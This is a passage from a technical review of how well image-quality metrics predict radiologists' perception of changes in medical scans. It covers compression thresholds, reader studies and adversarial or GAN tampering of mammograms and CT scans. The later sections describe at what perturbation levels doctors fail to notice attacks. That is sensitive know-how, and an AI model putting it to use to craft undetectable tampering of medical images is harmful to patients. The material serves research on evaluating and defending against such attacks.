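A high area doesn't guarantee that one cut-off will work for every scan. Kim and colleagues tested this in 2008 with 120 abdominal slices 0.67 mm thick and 120 slices 5 mm thick from the same places. Thin slices are noisier because fewer X-ray photons contribute to each point. The percentages below are the shares of images classed as different from the original, based on the radiologists' pooled answers.

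| Compression | Thin slices: mean PSNR | Thin slices: visible | Thick slices: mean PSNR | Thick slices: visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4:1 | 52.9 dB | 0% | not tested | not tested |
| 6:1 | 46.3 dB | 35% | 53.7 dB | 0% |
| 8:1 | 42.3 dB | 95% | 50.7 dB | 22% |
| 10:1 | 39.7 dB | 100% | 48.2 dB | 82% |
| 15:1 | not tested | not tested | 44.0 dB | 100% |

Thin slices are noisier than thick ones, and noise is hard to compress, so thin slices lose more information at any given compression ratio. But noise also makes the loss harder to see. Thick slices compressed at 10:1 had a higher PSNR than thin slices compressed at 6:1, yet radiologists could see the change in 82% of the thick slices, compared with 35% of the thin ones.

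The best PSNR cut-off was 45.6 dB for thin slices and 49.7 dB for thick ones, which correspond to typical errors of about 1.3 and 0.8 grey levels. PSNR did nearly as well as HDR-VDP within each thickness, but when Kim and colleagues (2008) pooled thin and thick slices, its area under the ROC curve fell to 0.93, against 0.97 for HDR-VDP. They then used a compromise PSNR cut-off of 48.4 dB to predict the visually lossless threshold of all 240 images. This cut-off was right for 124 images, too strict for 61 thin slices, and would have allowed visible damage in 49 thick ones. HDR-VDP was right for 183 images.

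PSNR and HDR-VDP performed more similarly on chest scans. *Prediction of perceptible artifacts in JPEG 2000-compressed chest CT images* (2008) reported areas under the ROC curve of 0.983 for PSNR and 0.984 for HDR-VDP, but the metrics predicted the right threshold for only 69% and 72% of the 100 images, respectively.

### How HDR-VDP models the eye

HDR-VDP handles mixed slices better because it estimates how much of a change the image will hide. *Predicting Visible Differences in High Dynamic Range Images* (Mantiuk, Daly and colleagues, 2005) introduced this version by extending an older model.

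The software first converts the pixel values of both images into the light the monitor emits. It needs the monitor's actual brightness because a bright display reveals more distortion than a dark one, as HDR-VDP's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain. A filter then imitates the scattering of light inside the eye, which washes out faint detail near bright areas.

Next, the software puts the light on a scale where a step of 1 is just noticeable. If ψ(l) is the luminance at position l on this scale, and t(y) is the smallest visible step at luminance y, the scale has to satisfy

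dψ/dl = t(ψ(l)).

In bright conditions, the smallest visible step in luminance is roughly proportional to the luminance itself, so the scale is logarithmic. This is Weber's law again, but here it comes from measurements of vision and a known display, whereas SSIM gets it by dividing by pixel values.

The eye is also less sensitive to very coarse and very fine patterns, so the model's contrast sensitivity function reduces them according to how many light-dark cycles fit into one degree of the viewer's visual field. In bright light, sensitivity peaks at about 7 cycles per degree. In the Seoul experiments, each CT pixel was about 0.6 mm wide on the screen and the radiologists sat 34 to 78 cm away. A pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next would have about 5 to 11 cycles per degree, close to the peak. On the same monitor, a chest radiograph shown at one image pixel per screen pixel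 would put that pattern at 14 to 33 cycles per degree. The eye is much less sensitive in that range, but a perturbation budget of 2 grey levels would allow the same pixel changes in both images.

The software then splits each image into bands, each containing patterns of a particular fineness and direction, much as the brain's visual cortex is thought to do. In the masking step, it reduces the difference between the images within each band, and reduces it more where they share more contrast. Fine scanner noise can hide fine speckle, but it does little to hide a broad smudge, which falls in another band. SSIM can't make this distinction within a window because its variance combines patterns of every fineness and direction.

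Finally, a psychometric function converts the remaining differences into probabilities of detection, and the software combines the bands into a map of these probabilities across the image. The Seoul group's calibration study pooled the map over neighbouring pixels and used the highest resulting probability as the image's score. A small, conspicuous patch can therefore largely determine this score, whereas it barely changes SSIM's average.

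### Fitting the model to radiologists' answers

Vision scientists had set HDR-VDP's parameters mainly with simple test patterns such as stripes. In *Calibration of the Visual Difference Predictor for Estimating Visibility of JPEG2000 Compression* (2010), Kim, Mantiuk and colleagues adjusted them to match radiologists' judgments of the 240 thin and thick slices. Five radiologists had compared each slice with one reversibly compressed copy and four irreversibly compressed ones, for a total of 1,200 pairs. The researchers fitted a psychometric function to the answers for each slice to find the compression ratio at which half of the radiologists would notice a difference.

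The researchers compressed every slice to its own threshold. On 120 randomly chosen slices, they tuned five model parameters, including the overall sensitivity and the strength of masking, to bring the predicted probability of detection as close as possible to 50%. They tested the tuned model on the other 120 slices by measuring the ROC area and by recording how much they had to strengthen or weaken each threshold-level change for the model to predict 50%. They also switched off parts of the model and recalibrated the rest.

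| Version of HDR-VDP | Error at the threshold | ROC area |
|---|---|---|
| Original parameters | 2.51 dB | 0.953 |
| Calibrated on CT | 1.23 dB | 0.964 |
| Calibrated, without light scatter | 1.29 dB | 0.966 |
| Calibrated, without frequency bands | 1.53 dB | 0.960 |
| Calibrated, without frequency bands or masking | 2.46 dB | 0.943 |

Calibration raised the area only slightly, but it cut the typical error at the threshold from about 33% to about 15% on the usual decibel scale for contrast. The reduction in error is more relevant to setting a limit on visibility. Of the parts removed, masking mattered most. Without masking and the frequency bands, even the calibrated model had a lower area than the full model with its original parameters.

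Fitting raised one masking parameter from 0.5 to 280. Kim, Mantiuk and colleagues list this among the implausible fitted values that may indicate overfitting or redundant parts of the model. The 120 test slices were new to the model, but the radiologists, compression software and display settings were the same as in the calibration.

### How much radiologists disagree

In *Development of an algorithm to automatically compress a CT image to visually lossless threshold*, Nam, Lee and colleagues (2018) measured a separate threshold for every reader and every image. Five radiologists each viewed 206 chest and abdominal CT images. For each image, a procedure called QUEST used the radiologist's answers so far to set the compression ratio for the next comparison, and estimated the threshold after 25 comparisons, for a total of 25,750 judgements across the experiment.

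The thresholds varied with slice thickness and radiation dose. They averaged 7.3:1 for 4 mm abdominal slices and 6.3:1 for 2 mm ones. For 3 mm chest slices, they averaged 9.2:1 at the standard dose and 7.5:1 at a low dose, which produces a noisier image.

The thresholds also varied between radiologists. The intraclass correlation between the five radiologists was only 0.56, where 1 would mean that they all gave each image the same threshold. In another experiment, on 50 chest radiographs, one radiologist called 14% of the pairs different at 15:1 compression and another called 70% different, although none of the five called more than 2% of the identical pairs different.

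Researchers usually handle disagreement among readers by taking the median or majority answer, and metrics agree well with that answer. Nam and colleagues found that PSNR and HDR-VDP each had an intraclass correlation of about 0.85 with the five radiologists' median threshold. If the 0.56 describes single readers, the standard formula for averaging gives a correlation of about 0.86 between two panels of five. PSNR would then match the panel about as well as a second panel of radiologists would, at least after the researchers had used the first panel's answers to set its cut-off.

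Matching the median reader's threshold is remarkable for such a crude formula, but it isn't enough for a security claim. Up to half of the readers may be able to see an attack that stays just below that threshold.

HDR-VDP's earlier advantage over PSNR had also nearly disappeared. Its predicted thresholds were off by 0.68 on average, compared with 0.73 for PSNR, and it took 68 seconds per image, while PSNR took 4. This experiment used slices 2 to 4 mm thick, a much narrower range than the 0.67 and 5 mm of the earlier work, so there was probably less variation in noise for a masking model to correct. Rafał Mantiuk, HDR-VDP's main developer, had co-written the Seoul group's earlier comparisons but took no part in this one.

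The most accurate predictor was a regression that estimated the threshold from the slice thickness, the X-ray exposure, the scanner's reconstruction filter and two measures of the original image's complexity, without using the compressed image. Its average error was 0.58.

### Flicking between images

The readers in these experiments usually flicked between the original and the compressed image on one monitor. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Comparison of three image comparison methods*, tested how much the viewing method matters. Five radiologists graded 50 CT images, 40 of them irreversibly compressed, in three ways: flicking directly between the two images, flicking with a blank screen in between, and viewing them side by side.

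Direct flicking was the fastest method and revealed the most differences. All five radiologists gave the compressed images lower fidelity grades when they used it. Four of the five also judged significantly fewer pairs to be indistinguishable than they did when viewing them side by side. Showing a blank screen between the images removed the advantage, presumably because it hid the flicker, as in the one-second test with photographs.

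The Seoul thresholds are therefore cautious estimates of what a radiologist would notice in ordinary work. They also make the visual checks in attack papers less convincing. Gabriel and Yusuf printed clean and altered X-rays side by side and saw no difference, but this is one of the less sensitive ways to detect changes. Bortsova and colleagues did see changes in X-rays side by side, and flicking between the images might have revealed fainter ones.

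But flicking between images doesn't guarantee a sensitive test. In *Determining optimal medical image compression*, Flint (2012) let 10 physicians switch rapidly between two versions of CT, MRI and X-ray images on ordinary computer screens. The physicians were radiologists, neurologists, neurosurgeons, lung and intensive-care specialists, and internists. Flint compressed the images with the older JPEG method, whose quality setting, Q, falls from 100 as compression increases. The physicians could not reliably pick the worse image of each pair at Q = 50 or above, which Flint equates with compression of about 15:1 or less. At 15:1, the Seoul radiologists had seen the damage in every thick abdominal slice.

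The compression methods differ, so the ratios aren't strictly comparable. Flint's screens were as small as 1,280 by 800 pixels, and some images were more than 2,300 pixels wide, so the physicians could not see the largest images at full detail. Each quality level also had only 80 comparisons, too few to easily distinguish a true success rate of 55% from guessing. Flint co-founded a company that makes software for sharing medical images and benefits if strong compression is acceptable.

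In another part of the study, eight physicians scrolled through increasingly compressed versions of an image and stopped where the damage became clinically meaningful. They stopped at Q = 23 on average, well beyond the point where the physicians in the paired test began to see a difference.

### From compression to attacks

The CT experiments tested metrics with radiologists and near the point where changes become visible, which the rating studies with photographs mostly did not. They varied the scan and the amount of damage, but hardly ever the kind of damage. JPEG2000 breaks an image into small wave patterns and rounds off their strengths, more coarsely at stronger compression. For each scan, the damage therefore varies only in degree, and a metric only has to identify the level at which it becomes visible. Almost any measure of error rises with compression, which is why the compression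 ratio alone predicts visibility so well.

An attacker can change the pixels in any combination that fools the model, not just in the way compression does. The regression by Nam and colleagues shows how much the good results depend on the damage being of a fixed kind. It could predict the threshold without the altered image because compression alters images in a predictable way. Its prediction would stay the same even if the alteration were a white square pasted onto the scan.

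If the compression cut-offs also applied to attacks, they would cast doubt on many claims of invisibility. An FGSM attack with a budget of 2 grey levels has a PSNR of about 42 dB. Radiologists could see compression in 95% of the thin slices at an average of 42.3 dB, and in all the thick ones at 44.0 dB. The MRI attack by Buğday and colleagues had a PSNR of roughly 50 dB, which is still in a range where some thick slices looked different. But an attack's grain may blend into scanner noise, whereas compression can smear the natural texture of an organ, which the Seoul group had asked its readers to examine. At the same PSNR, an attack could be more or less visible than compression.

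Display settings limit the comparison further. The abdominal experiments that fitted HDR-VDP and measured individual thresholds used a fixed window of 400 Hounsfield units and did not let readers magnify the image. A narrower window amplifies both the change and the scanner noise, so the noise still masks the change to some extent, but a difference that was too faint to see at the wider setting may become visible. Magnification also affects visibility. Doubling the size of the chest radiograph described above would lower its finest speckle from 14 to 7 cycles per degree for the closest reader, the frequency at which the eye is most sensitive.

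HDR-VDP is a better candidate than PSNR for judging unfamiliar changes because it takes the display into account and models masking. But its developers, Kim, Mantiuk and colleagues, called a model that works for every kind of image change "probably an unreachable goal at the moment", though they concluded that a model calibrated for one task can be reliable.

The following year, Mantiuk, Kim and colleagues rebuilt the model almost completely in *HDR-VDP-2*. HDR-VDP's *Metric fitting results* describe a test set for the model that adds white noise, JPEG damage, blur and stripes to complex images, a much wider range than compression alone. Still, the new model has a setting for the eye's peak sensitivity that researchers need to calibrate for each dataset. Mantiuk's group at the University of Cambridge has since produced further models, including ColorVideoVDP in 2024.

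None of the CT experiments included an adversarial perturbation. Setting a cut-off for FGSM noise or patches would require showing radiologists scans with that type of perturbation. Each cut-off would also need testing on more than one type of scan, given the 4 dB gap between thin and thick slices.

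## Radiologists' ratings of image quality compared with metric scores

In the compression experiments, radiologists reported whether they could see a change. In other studies, radiologists rate the quality of visibly damaged images, and researchers check whether a metric ranks the images in a similar order. Much of SSIM's reputation comes from tests of this kind on photographs, but results on medical images conflict.

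### Metrics that matched ratings of motion

*Agreement of image quality metrics with radiological evaluation* (Marchetto, Eichhorn et al., 2025) reports some of the best results for SSIM. The study used brain MRI scans of 31 healthy volunteers, who lay still for one scan and moved their heads during others, so the blur and ghosting came from real motion. Two neuroradiologists and two newly qualified radiographers rated the scans of 22 volunteers from 1 (completely non-diagnostic) to 5 (perfect), judging each scan by its worst slice. One of the neuroradiologists rated the other nine volunteers' scans.

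The researchers tested five full-reference metrics, using the still scan as the original. Besides SSIM, PSNR and LPIPS, they included FSIM, which compares edges, and VIF, which estimates how much of the original's visual information survives. All five correlated strongly with the ratings.

The correlations dropped substantially when Marchetto and colleagues scored the whole image instead of the brain alone. Air filled more than 60% of each image. If 60% of an image is air, and the air scores 0.5 because its faint noise differs from the original's, the mean SSIM drops by 0.3 even when the brain matches perfectly. In *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction*, Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues (2021) describe a team that lost about that much by setting the air around the head to nearly zero, and call the loss clinically irrelevant.

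Air can also inflate an image's mean SSIM. If an attack leaves the air unchanged, SSIM there is 1, so in an image that is 60% air and 40% brain, a mean of 0.95 corresponds to a mean of only 0.875 in the brain.

Correlations were also weaker when the researchers scaled each scan by its darkest and brightest values, because one very bright spot can shift every other grey level. If the brightest point in the moving scan is 20% brighter than in the still one, dividing by it makes all other tissue 17% darker than it should be. Scaling by the 1st and 99.9th percentiles, which ignores such outliers, worked best.

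### Why other studies found weaker agreement

Marchetto and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which SSIM and PSNR did worse than other full-reference metrics. In one, five radiologists gave 1,017 scores to 414 MR images of the brain and abdomen, which the researchers had degraded with noise, blur, missing data, motion or compression. Six of the ten metrics tested, including VIF, FSIM and HDR-VDP, had a higher rank correlation with the radiologists' scores than SSIM did. SSIM never correlated better with the scores than root mean squared error, a simple pixel measure that SSIM was supposed to improve on.

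Mixing types of damage probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Suppose the rank correlation between SSIM and radiologists' ratings is perfect among blurred images and among noisy images, but a blurred image rated 3 scores 0.85 and a noisy image rated 4 scores 0.70. Pooling the two sets would then lower the correlation. Marchetto and colleagues studied only motion, so this problem could hardly arise in their study, but it does arise when an attacker can choose between grain, patches and warping.

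The ratings also depend on what the raters are asked to judge. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026) reports how radiologists and reporting radiographers rated the diagnostic usability of 323 chest X-rays and 1,571 altered versions on a four-point scale. The altered versions were made by changing the scanner's own display settings, such as contrast and sharpness. SSIM and PSNR often did not match the ratings. Changing these settings can shift many grey levels while leaving the anatomy readable, so an image's distance from the clinicians' preferred version is a poor guide to its usability.

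Some comparisons have no clean original image. *Quantitative gamma-based evaluation of a novel four-dimensional computed tomography reconstruction algorithm* (2026) evaluates two ways of reconstructing CT scans that follow a patient's breathing. In 30 patients, SSIM had almost no correlation with readers' ratings (below 0.1). The best metric, which used tolerances of 50 Hounsfield units and 2 mm, had a correlation of 0.59. Low similarity between two such reconstructions may only mean that one of them has corrected an artefact.

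Breger and colleagues looked for individual cases where the metrics failed, and had at least one specialist in each type of imaging judge the examples. One example uses seven reconstructions of a simulated cone-beam CT scan of a head, with realistic noise added to the measurements. PSNR and LPIPS both gave one reconstruction a score that did not match its appearance, and SSIM did the same for a different one. The researchers also found failures in MRI, X-ray, microscope and eye images. They chose the examples to show what can go wrong, so the collection cannot be used to estimate how often the metrics fail.

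### Invented anatomy with a high SSIM

Radiologists in the 2020 fastMRI challenge found serious errors in images that had scored well on SSIM. An MRI scanner collects its measurements line by line, so collecting only a quarter or an eighth of the lines shortens the scan. The teams trained neural networks to reconstruct brain images from this incomplete data. The organisers chose three finalists in each of three tracks by SSIM, measured against the complete scan. Six radiologists then ranked the finalists' images of 18 cases by how well they showed any disease.

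In 16 of the 18 cases, the finalist with the highest SSIM also got the radiologists' highest rating. This is the challenge's best evidence for SSIM, but the 16 matches largely reflect agreement about one team, which won all three tracks on both SSIM and the radiologists' rankings. The radiologists also saw only the finalists, so they could not identify good reconstructions that had been eliminated for low SSIM.

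Some of the finalists' networks created false structures, and others made an abnormality look like a normal fold or blood vessel. Muckley and colleagues report that these images had high SSIM scores, and they call such features unacceptable.

Errors like these have little effect on a metric that averages over the whole image. In *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026) calculated that erasing a stroke of 100 cubic millimetres, about 6 mm across if it were round, would change the PSNR of the whole scan by about 0.03 dB under their assumptions about the remaining error.

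If a network replaced a lesion with a normal-looking fold, a radiologist who had the complete scan could see the change, but one who had only the reconstruction might suspect nothing and miss the disease. The reconstruction would show no sign of tampering, but it would differ visibly from the original and probably change the reading. A high SSIM doesn't show whether an attack has failed to be imperceptible because the image looks tampered with, because it differs visibly from the original, or because it changes the reading.

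### Why a strong correlation gives no detection limit

Suppose a metric has a correlation of 0.90 with radiologists' ratings across images ranging from perfect to useless. The square of 0.90 is 0.81, so a straight line fitted to the metric accounts for 81% of the variation in the ratings and leaves 19% unexplained.

Attack studies use a much narrower range, because they are concerned with images that look nearly perfect. If the metric values spread only a fifth as widely, the variation they account for shrinks by a factor of 25, from 0.81 to 0.0324. The scatter stays at 0.19, so the correlation becomes

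r = √(0.0324 / (0.0324 + 0.19)) = 0.38.

The same metric, with the same errors, now accounts for only 15% of the variation. This calculation assumes a straight-line relationship and equal scatter at every level of damage. Real ratings may scatter less near the top of the scale, where many raters give every image full marks, but identical ratings can't show where a change becomes visible either.

In the fastMRI challenge track that used a quarter of the data, the top four teams all had a mean SSIM between 0.955 and 0.965. Radiologists ranked a finalist that scored 0.959 above one that scored 0.960. The radiologists' agreement with one another in this track was 0.457 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.781 in the track where the teams' scores were furthest apart.

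Even a perfect correlation between SSIM and radiologists' ratings would not be enough to set a limit. If every radiologist became one point stricter, the correlation would stay the same, but images would stop looking perfect at a higher SSIM. Fytas and colleagues deliberately removed strictness from their data by subtracting each rater's average score and dividing by the spread of that rater's scores. This is sensible for ranking images, but it discards the information needed to set a limit.

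In *The quest for “diagnostically lossless” medical image compression* (2014), Kowalik-Urbaniak, Brunet and colleagues came closer to a usable limit. Two radiologists viewed 100 compressed CT images beside their originals, twice each, and marked each one acceptable or unacceptable. They were told to reject an image for any noticeable distortion, so the experiment tested visibility more than diagnosis, despite the study's title. SSIM matched their answers better than the mean squared error, the compression ratio or the JPEG quality setting.

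To set a threshold, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of acceptances at each SSIM score. For 99% confidence that an image was acceptable, the threshold would be the score at which the curve reached 0.99. This is a sound way to turn readers' answers into a threshold, and it worked with damage ranging from barely to fairly noticeable.

The resulting threshold would be hard to apply to scores from standard software, though, because the researchers cut away the background and the skull, dropped SSIM's luminance term and searched for the best value of its constant. Zhou Wang, who led the development of SSIM, co-wrote the paper. In the larger Seoul experiment, MS-SSIM had no clear advantage over PSNR.

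### Whether readers can still find the lesion

A radiologist's opinion of an image doesn't show what the radiologist can find in it. *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes opinions and metrics from task-based assessment, and warns that an enhanced image can look appealing and score well on metrics while depicting a small lesion poorly.

Task-based assessment measures how well an observer (a person or a program) performs a specific task, such as detecting a lesion, on a set of images. Researchers have to test many images because the same lesion may stand out against one background and vanish against another. According to Mai and colleagues, Harrison Barrett and others developed this approach decades before deep learning.

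In *Task-Based Assessment for Neural Networks*, Herman, Roca and colleagues (2022) found a case in which SSIM rose while detection of simulated lesions fell. They removed part of the data from brain MRI scans and trained networks to reconstruct the images. They added a small, blurred disc to the data of some test images to imitate a subtle lesion. Four observers, none of them radiologists, saw two reconstructions at a time on a medical monitor in a dark room and chose the one with the disc, which was always in the centre. Each observer made 200 choices at each level of data reduction, and guessing would have been right half the time.

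| Data reduction | Mean SSIM | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 94.5% |
| 2-fold | 0.917 | 91.6% |
| 3-fold | 0.922 | 77.6% |
| 4-fold | 0.857 | 76.0% |
| 5-fold | 0.844 | 64.1% |

From 2-fold to 3-fold reduction, SSIM rose slightly, but the observers' detection fell by 14 percentage points. From 3-fold to 4-fold, SSIM fell sharply, but detection barely changed. Someone choosing by SSIM would accept 3-fold reduction, whereas the observers' results favour stopping at 2-fold.

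Percentages understate the loss because they run from 50% (guessing) to 100%. Vision researchers often convert them to d′, the distance between the observer's typical impressions of images with and without the lesion, measured in standard deviations. For a choice between two images, the proportion correct is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. By this formula, d′ fell from about 1.95 to 1.07, so the disc became a little over half as detectable.

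SSIM rose by only 0.005, and it fell by 0.002 when Herman and colleagues trained the networks on fewer images. They also measured SSIM on scans without the disc. But a second set of networks, trained to minimise squared error, showed the same pattern. SSIM rose from 0.901 to 0.910, and correct choices fell from 92.8% to 79.9%.

Removing noise can have a similar effect. Yu, Rahman and colleagues (2023), in *Need for Objective Task-based Evaluation of Deep Learning-Based Denoising Methods*, simulated heart scans of 4,800 patients, half of them with a region of poor blood flow. They reduced the radiation dose to between 5% and 20% of normal and used neural networks to clean up the noisy images. SSIM improved significantly at every dose and for every type of defect, but detection of the defects did not. The network erased real defects in some images and created false ones in others.

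The observer in this experiment was a program that other researchers had validated against people on the same kind of task. It crops the area around the possible defect and measures how much pattern there is in five bands, from coarse to fine. It then weights the five measurements to separate healthy from diseased hearts as well as possible. Its signal-to-noise ratio is given by

SNR² = Δᵀ K⁻¹ Δ,

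where Δ is the average difference between the measurements with and without a defect, and K describes how the measurements vary and how they vary together. With a single measurement, this is just the average difference divided by the standard deviation. If denoising cut the standard deviation by 30% but the difference by 40%, the SNR would fall by 14%, even though the image looked cleaner and most of its pixels were closer to the original. Yu and colleagues found that both quantities shrank in their scans, and that the loss of contrast outweighed the reduction in noise.

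The result also depends on the observer. In *Assessing the Impact of Deep Neural Network-based Image Denoising* (2021), deeper denoising networks improved SSIM but made a signal harder for a numerical observer to detect. A shallow network could help a simple observer. Processing cannot add information for an ideal observer, which already uses everything in the image, but it can make the existing information easier for a less capable observer to use.

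Task performance is distinct from both rated quality and the visibility of a change. Coarse grain lowers a quality rating and is easy to see beside the original, but a large tumour may remain just as easy to find. Denoising can raise the quality rating while hiding a faint defect. A limit on visibility, such as the visually lossless threshold, protects every task that people perform, but it also rules out many harmless changes. Task-based results apply only to the task tested. The observers in the MRI experiment knew what to look for and where, so their scores are weak evidence of how well people would detect an unexpected finding elsewhere in the scan.

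In an attack study, a lesion-detection test could support the claim that the attack does not change how radiologists read the image for that lesion, but not the claim that it makes no visible difference.

### SSIM as a rough screen

Eulig, Ommer and Kachelrieß (2024) write in *Benchmarking deep learning‐based low‐dose CT image denoising algorithms* that SSIM and PSNR usually disagree with human readers on medical images, but that most researchers still use them because reader studies take so much time and money. Of the 263 studies of brain MRI reconstruction that Mai and colleagues reviewed, only 18 recorded both a metric and a reader assessment on the same data. Mai and colleagues classified the studies mainly from their titles and abstracts, so the true number is probably higher. None of the 263 used a model observer like the one in the heart study.

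The choice of metric can also affect which method looks best. Eulig and colleagues compared eight denoising networks. The network that ranked first on SSIM, PSNR and VIF combined ranked sixth on the similarity of radiomic features. No radiologists took part, so we don't know which ranking they would endorse. When the researchers measured pixel error only in small boxes around 11 lesions, the top three networks from the combined ranking kept their places, which gives some support to the usual metrics.

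It is still reasonable to use SSIM to find gross damage. It tracked ratings of real motion well, and the radiologists' winner in the fastMRI challenge also had the highest SSIM score. A researcher with 10,000 attacked X-rays can't show them all to radiologists, but can use low scores within the lungs to find the ones that an attack has plainly ruined. The score should cover the anatomy but not the surrounding air, and researchers should report the lowest score on the SSIM map along with the mean. Marchetto and colleagues recommend using several metrics, and VIF is a good candidate for medical images given its results with radiologists.

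If a metric screen rejects an image because of a harmless change in brightness, the researcher loses one image out of thousands. If it passes an image with a visible patch, the study needs a radiologist to catch the mistake. Screening can therefore precede a reader study but not replace it. It also becomes less useful as attacks get fainter. A score of 0.60 in the lungs is a good reason to look at the image, but the ratings don't show that an attack scoring 0.99 is less visible than one scoring 0.98.

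## Studies in which doctors read attacked or altered images

Few attack studies have shown the altered images to doctors, and those that did gave them different tasks. In some, doctors reported whether they could see noise. In others, they judged whether the image looked genuine, and in several they only made a diagnosis. A doctor may notice the noise and still make the same diagnosis, so each result supports only a claim about the task the doctors performed.

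### Looking for noise

Most attack papers seem to use "imperceptible" to mean *no visible difference*, but few studies have tested that claim with doctors. *When Background Matters* describes an attack on medical vision-language models that leaves the diagnostically important region alone and changes up to ten square patches of background. Its budget is 16/255, or 16 grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Three medical interns, supervised by a senior expert, scored 30 cases per type of imaging for this attack and for two earlier ones. A score of 5 meant that the altered image was indistinguishable from the original, 3 that the changes were noticeable but the image was still interpretable, and 1 that artefacts ruled out a diagnosis.

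The new attack averaged 3.5 and the older ones 3.1 and 1.5. The paper calls the new attack imperceptible, but 3.5 is closer to "noticeable" than to "indistinguishable". For example, the average would be 3.5 if the interns gave a quarter of the images a 5 and the rest a 3. The paper reports no scores for unaltered images, so we don't know what score the interns would have given an ordinary ultrasound scan. The interns also had to score how much the attack harmed the AI's report, so they knew the images had been attacked and may have looked harder for damage than a doctor normally would.

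If all three attacks used the same budget, as they do in the paper's comparison of budgets, average scores ranged from 1.5 to 3.5 under a single limit on pixel change. A similarity score from a medical neural network ranked the attacks in the same order as the interns did, with values of 0.85, 0.75 and 0.59. But three averages are too few to show where changes become visible.

Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, measured a detection threshold, but with only one doctor. They cut three small tiles from microscope slides of kidney cancer and attacked each one with PGD at 50 strengths, from ε = 0 to 0.5. The doctor, who did not know the strengths, sorted the tiles into "noise detectable" and "no noise detectable". They fitted a logistic curve to the answers and found a threshold of 0.19 for attacks on a convolutional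 network and 0.13 for a vision transformer.

They do not state the intensity scale. An ε of 0.19 is 48 grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and 24 if they run from −1 to 1. Bortsova and colleagues used at most 7.7 grey levels and could see changes in tissue images within that range. The difference in method probably explains much of this gap. Bortsova and colleagues had the originals beside the altered images, whereas this doctor judged each tile alone and had to decide whether its grain was noise or stained tissue. The doctor's task was therefore closer to a test for *no sign of tampering*. PGD also need not change any pixel by the full ε, so the actual changes may have been smaller.

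The experiment has too few clean images to show how often the doctor reported noise that wasn't there. Each network's 150 images showed three tiles at 50 noise strengths, starting at zero, so only three images were unaltered. The doctor also saw the same three tiles repeatedly and may have learned what they looked like when clean.

None of this undermines the study's main conclusion. At ε = 0.0015, a change of less than half a grey level on either scale, the convolutional network's AUC for telling apart the types of kidney cancer fell from 0.960 to 0.429. Saving the tile as an ordinary 8-bit file would erase a change that small. However, the study's threshold would be misleading as a limit for other studies. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues describe ε = 0.1 as at the threshold of human perception, and a researcher who used it as a limit would allow changes of 13 to 25 grey levels.

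None of the studies covered here measured both SSIM and radiologists' detection thresholds for adversarial perturbations. When an attack paper reports an SSIM of 0.95 or 0.98 on chest X-rays, it is not known how often radiologists would detect a change with that score.

### Judging whether a mammogram is genuine

Researchers have tested *no sign of tampering* more thoroughly, mostly with attacks that change the anatomy shown in the image. These attacks often use a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one neural network learns to make images that fool a second, while the second learns to tell them from real ones.

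Zhou and colleagues trained GANs to insert cancerous tissue into normal mammograms and remove it from others. A cancer-detection network misclassified the altered versions of 69.1% of the cases it had originally classified correctly. Five breast-imaging specialists then labeled 436 images, half of them altered, as real, not real or unsure. They next studied 100 examples, each showing an original, its altered version and the difference between the two, and labeled 440 new images.

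| Reader (years of experience) | Fakes caught before the lesson | Genuine images accepted before | Fakes caught after the lesson | Genuine images accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (14) | 29% | 94% | 30% | 85% |
| 2 (13) | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 3 (12) | 35% | 100% | 51% | 97% |
| 4 (7) | 71% | 94% | 70% | 95% |
| 5 (under 1) | 44% | 61% | 27% | 65% |

The study's headline result is that the readers caught 29% to 71% of the fakes, but these figures are misleading without the share of genuine images accepted. Before the lesson, Reader 5 caught 44% of the fakes and Reader 3 caught 35%. But Reader 3 accepted every genuine image, while Reader 5 failed to accept 39% of them, so Reader 5's answers were barely better than guessing.

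The lesson seems to have helped only Reader 3. Reader 2 caught more fakes afterwards but rejected correspondingly more genuine mammograms, and so became more suspicious but no better at telling the two apart. The five readers' average accuracy was 64% both before and after the lesson. Zhou and colleagues are more hopeful about teaching because they consider a false alarm less harmful than a missed attack. Their study can't isolate the lesson's effect, because every reader took it and the second set of images was new.

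The readers did not have to diagnose anything, so the study can't show whether the fakes they missed would also have misled them about cancer.

In *Injecting and removing malignant features in mammography with CycleGAN* (Becker, Jendele and colleagues, 2018), three radiologists rated how likely they would be to recall each patient, on a scale from 1 to 5, and marked whether each image was real or modified. They knew beforehand that a computer had modified some of the images. The first test used 30 original and 30 modified mammograms, all shrunk to 256 × 256 pixels. One radiologist picked out the modified images slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.66, while the other two performed at about chance, with AUCs of 0.48 and 0.50.

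The second test used 72 images of 512 × 408 pixels, and all three radiologists now detected the modifications reliably, with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.97. The GAN had left a faint grid pattern, which was easier to see at the higher resolution. But by then the radiologists also knew the results of the first test and roughly what kind of artefact to look for, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the higher resolution and how much from this knowledge.

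Higher resolution does not always make fakes easier to spot. Two of the specialists in the study by Zhou and colleagues also sorted mammograms made at 1,024 × 832 pixels and were somewhat more accurate with these than with the 1,728 × 1,408 versions. Reader 1 caught 61% of the smaller fakes and 29% of the larger ones. A better generator can apparently use the extra pixels to add convincing detail, whereas the 2018 generator produced a visible grid. Neither study used mammograms at full clinical resolution.

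### What a warning does

In both mammography studies, readers could tell from the answer options alone that some images might be fake. A radiologist at work normally has no such hint. The three radiologists in *CT-GAN* began without one, and spent about ten minutes on each of 80 lung scans thinking that they were simply diagnosing cancer. Nearly all the insertions and removals fooled them. After they were warned, the success rate fell to 70% for insertions but only to 90% for removals. *Machine Learning based Medical Image Deepfake Detection* (2021) cites lower figures for the same experiment after the warning, 60% and 87%, which make the gap between the two kinds of attack wider.

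One plausible reason for the gap is that an inserted nodule gives a suspicious reader something to examine, while a removed one leaves only ordinary-looking lung. The warning may not be the only cause of the drop, because the radiologists read 20 other scans after it and their task had changed from diagnosing patients to identifying fake, real and removed nodules.

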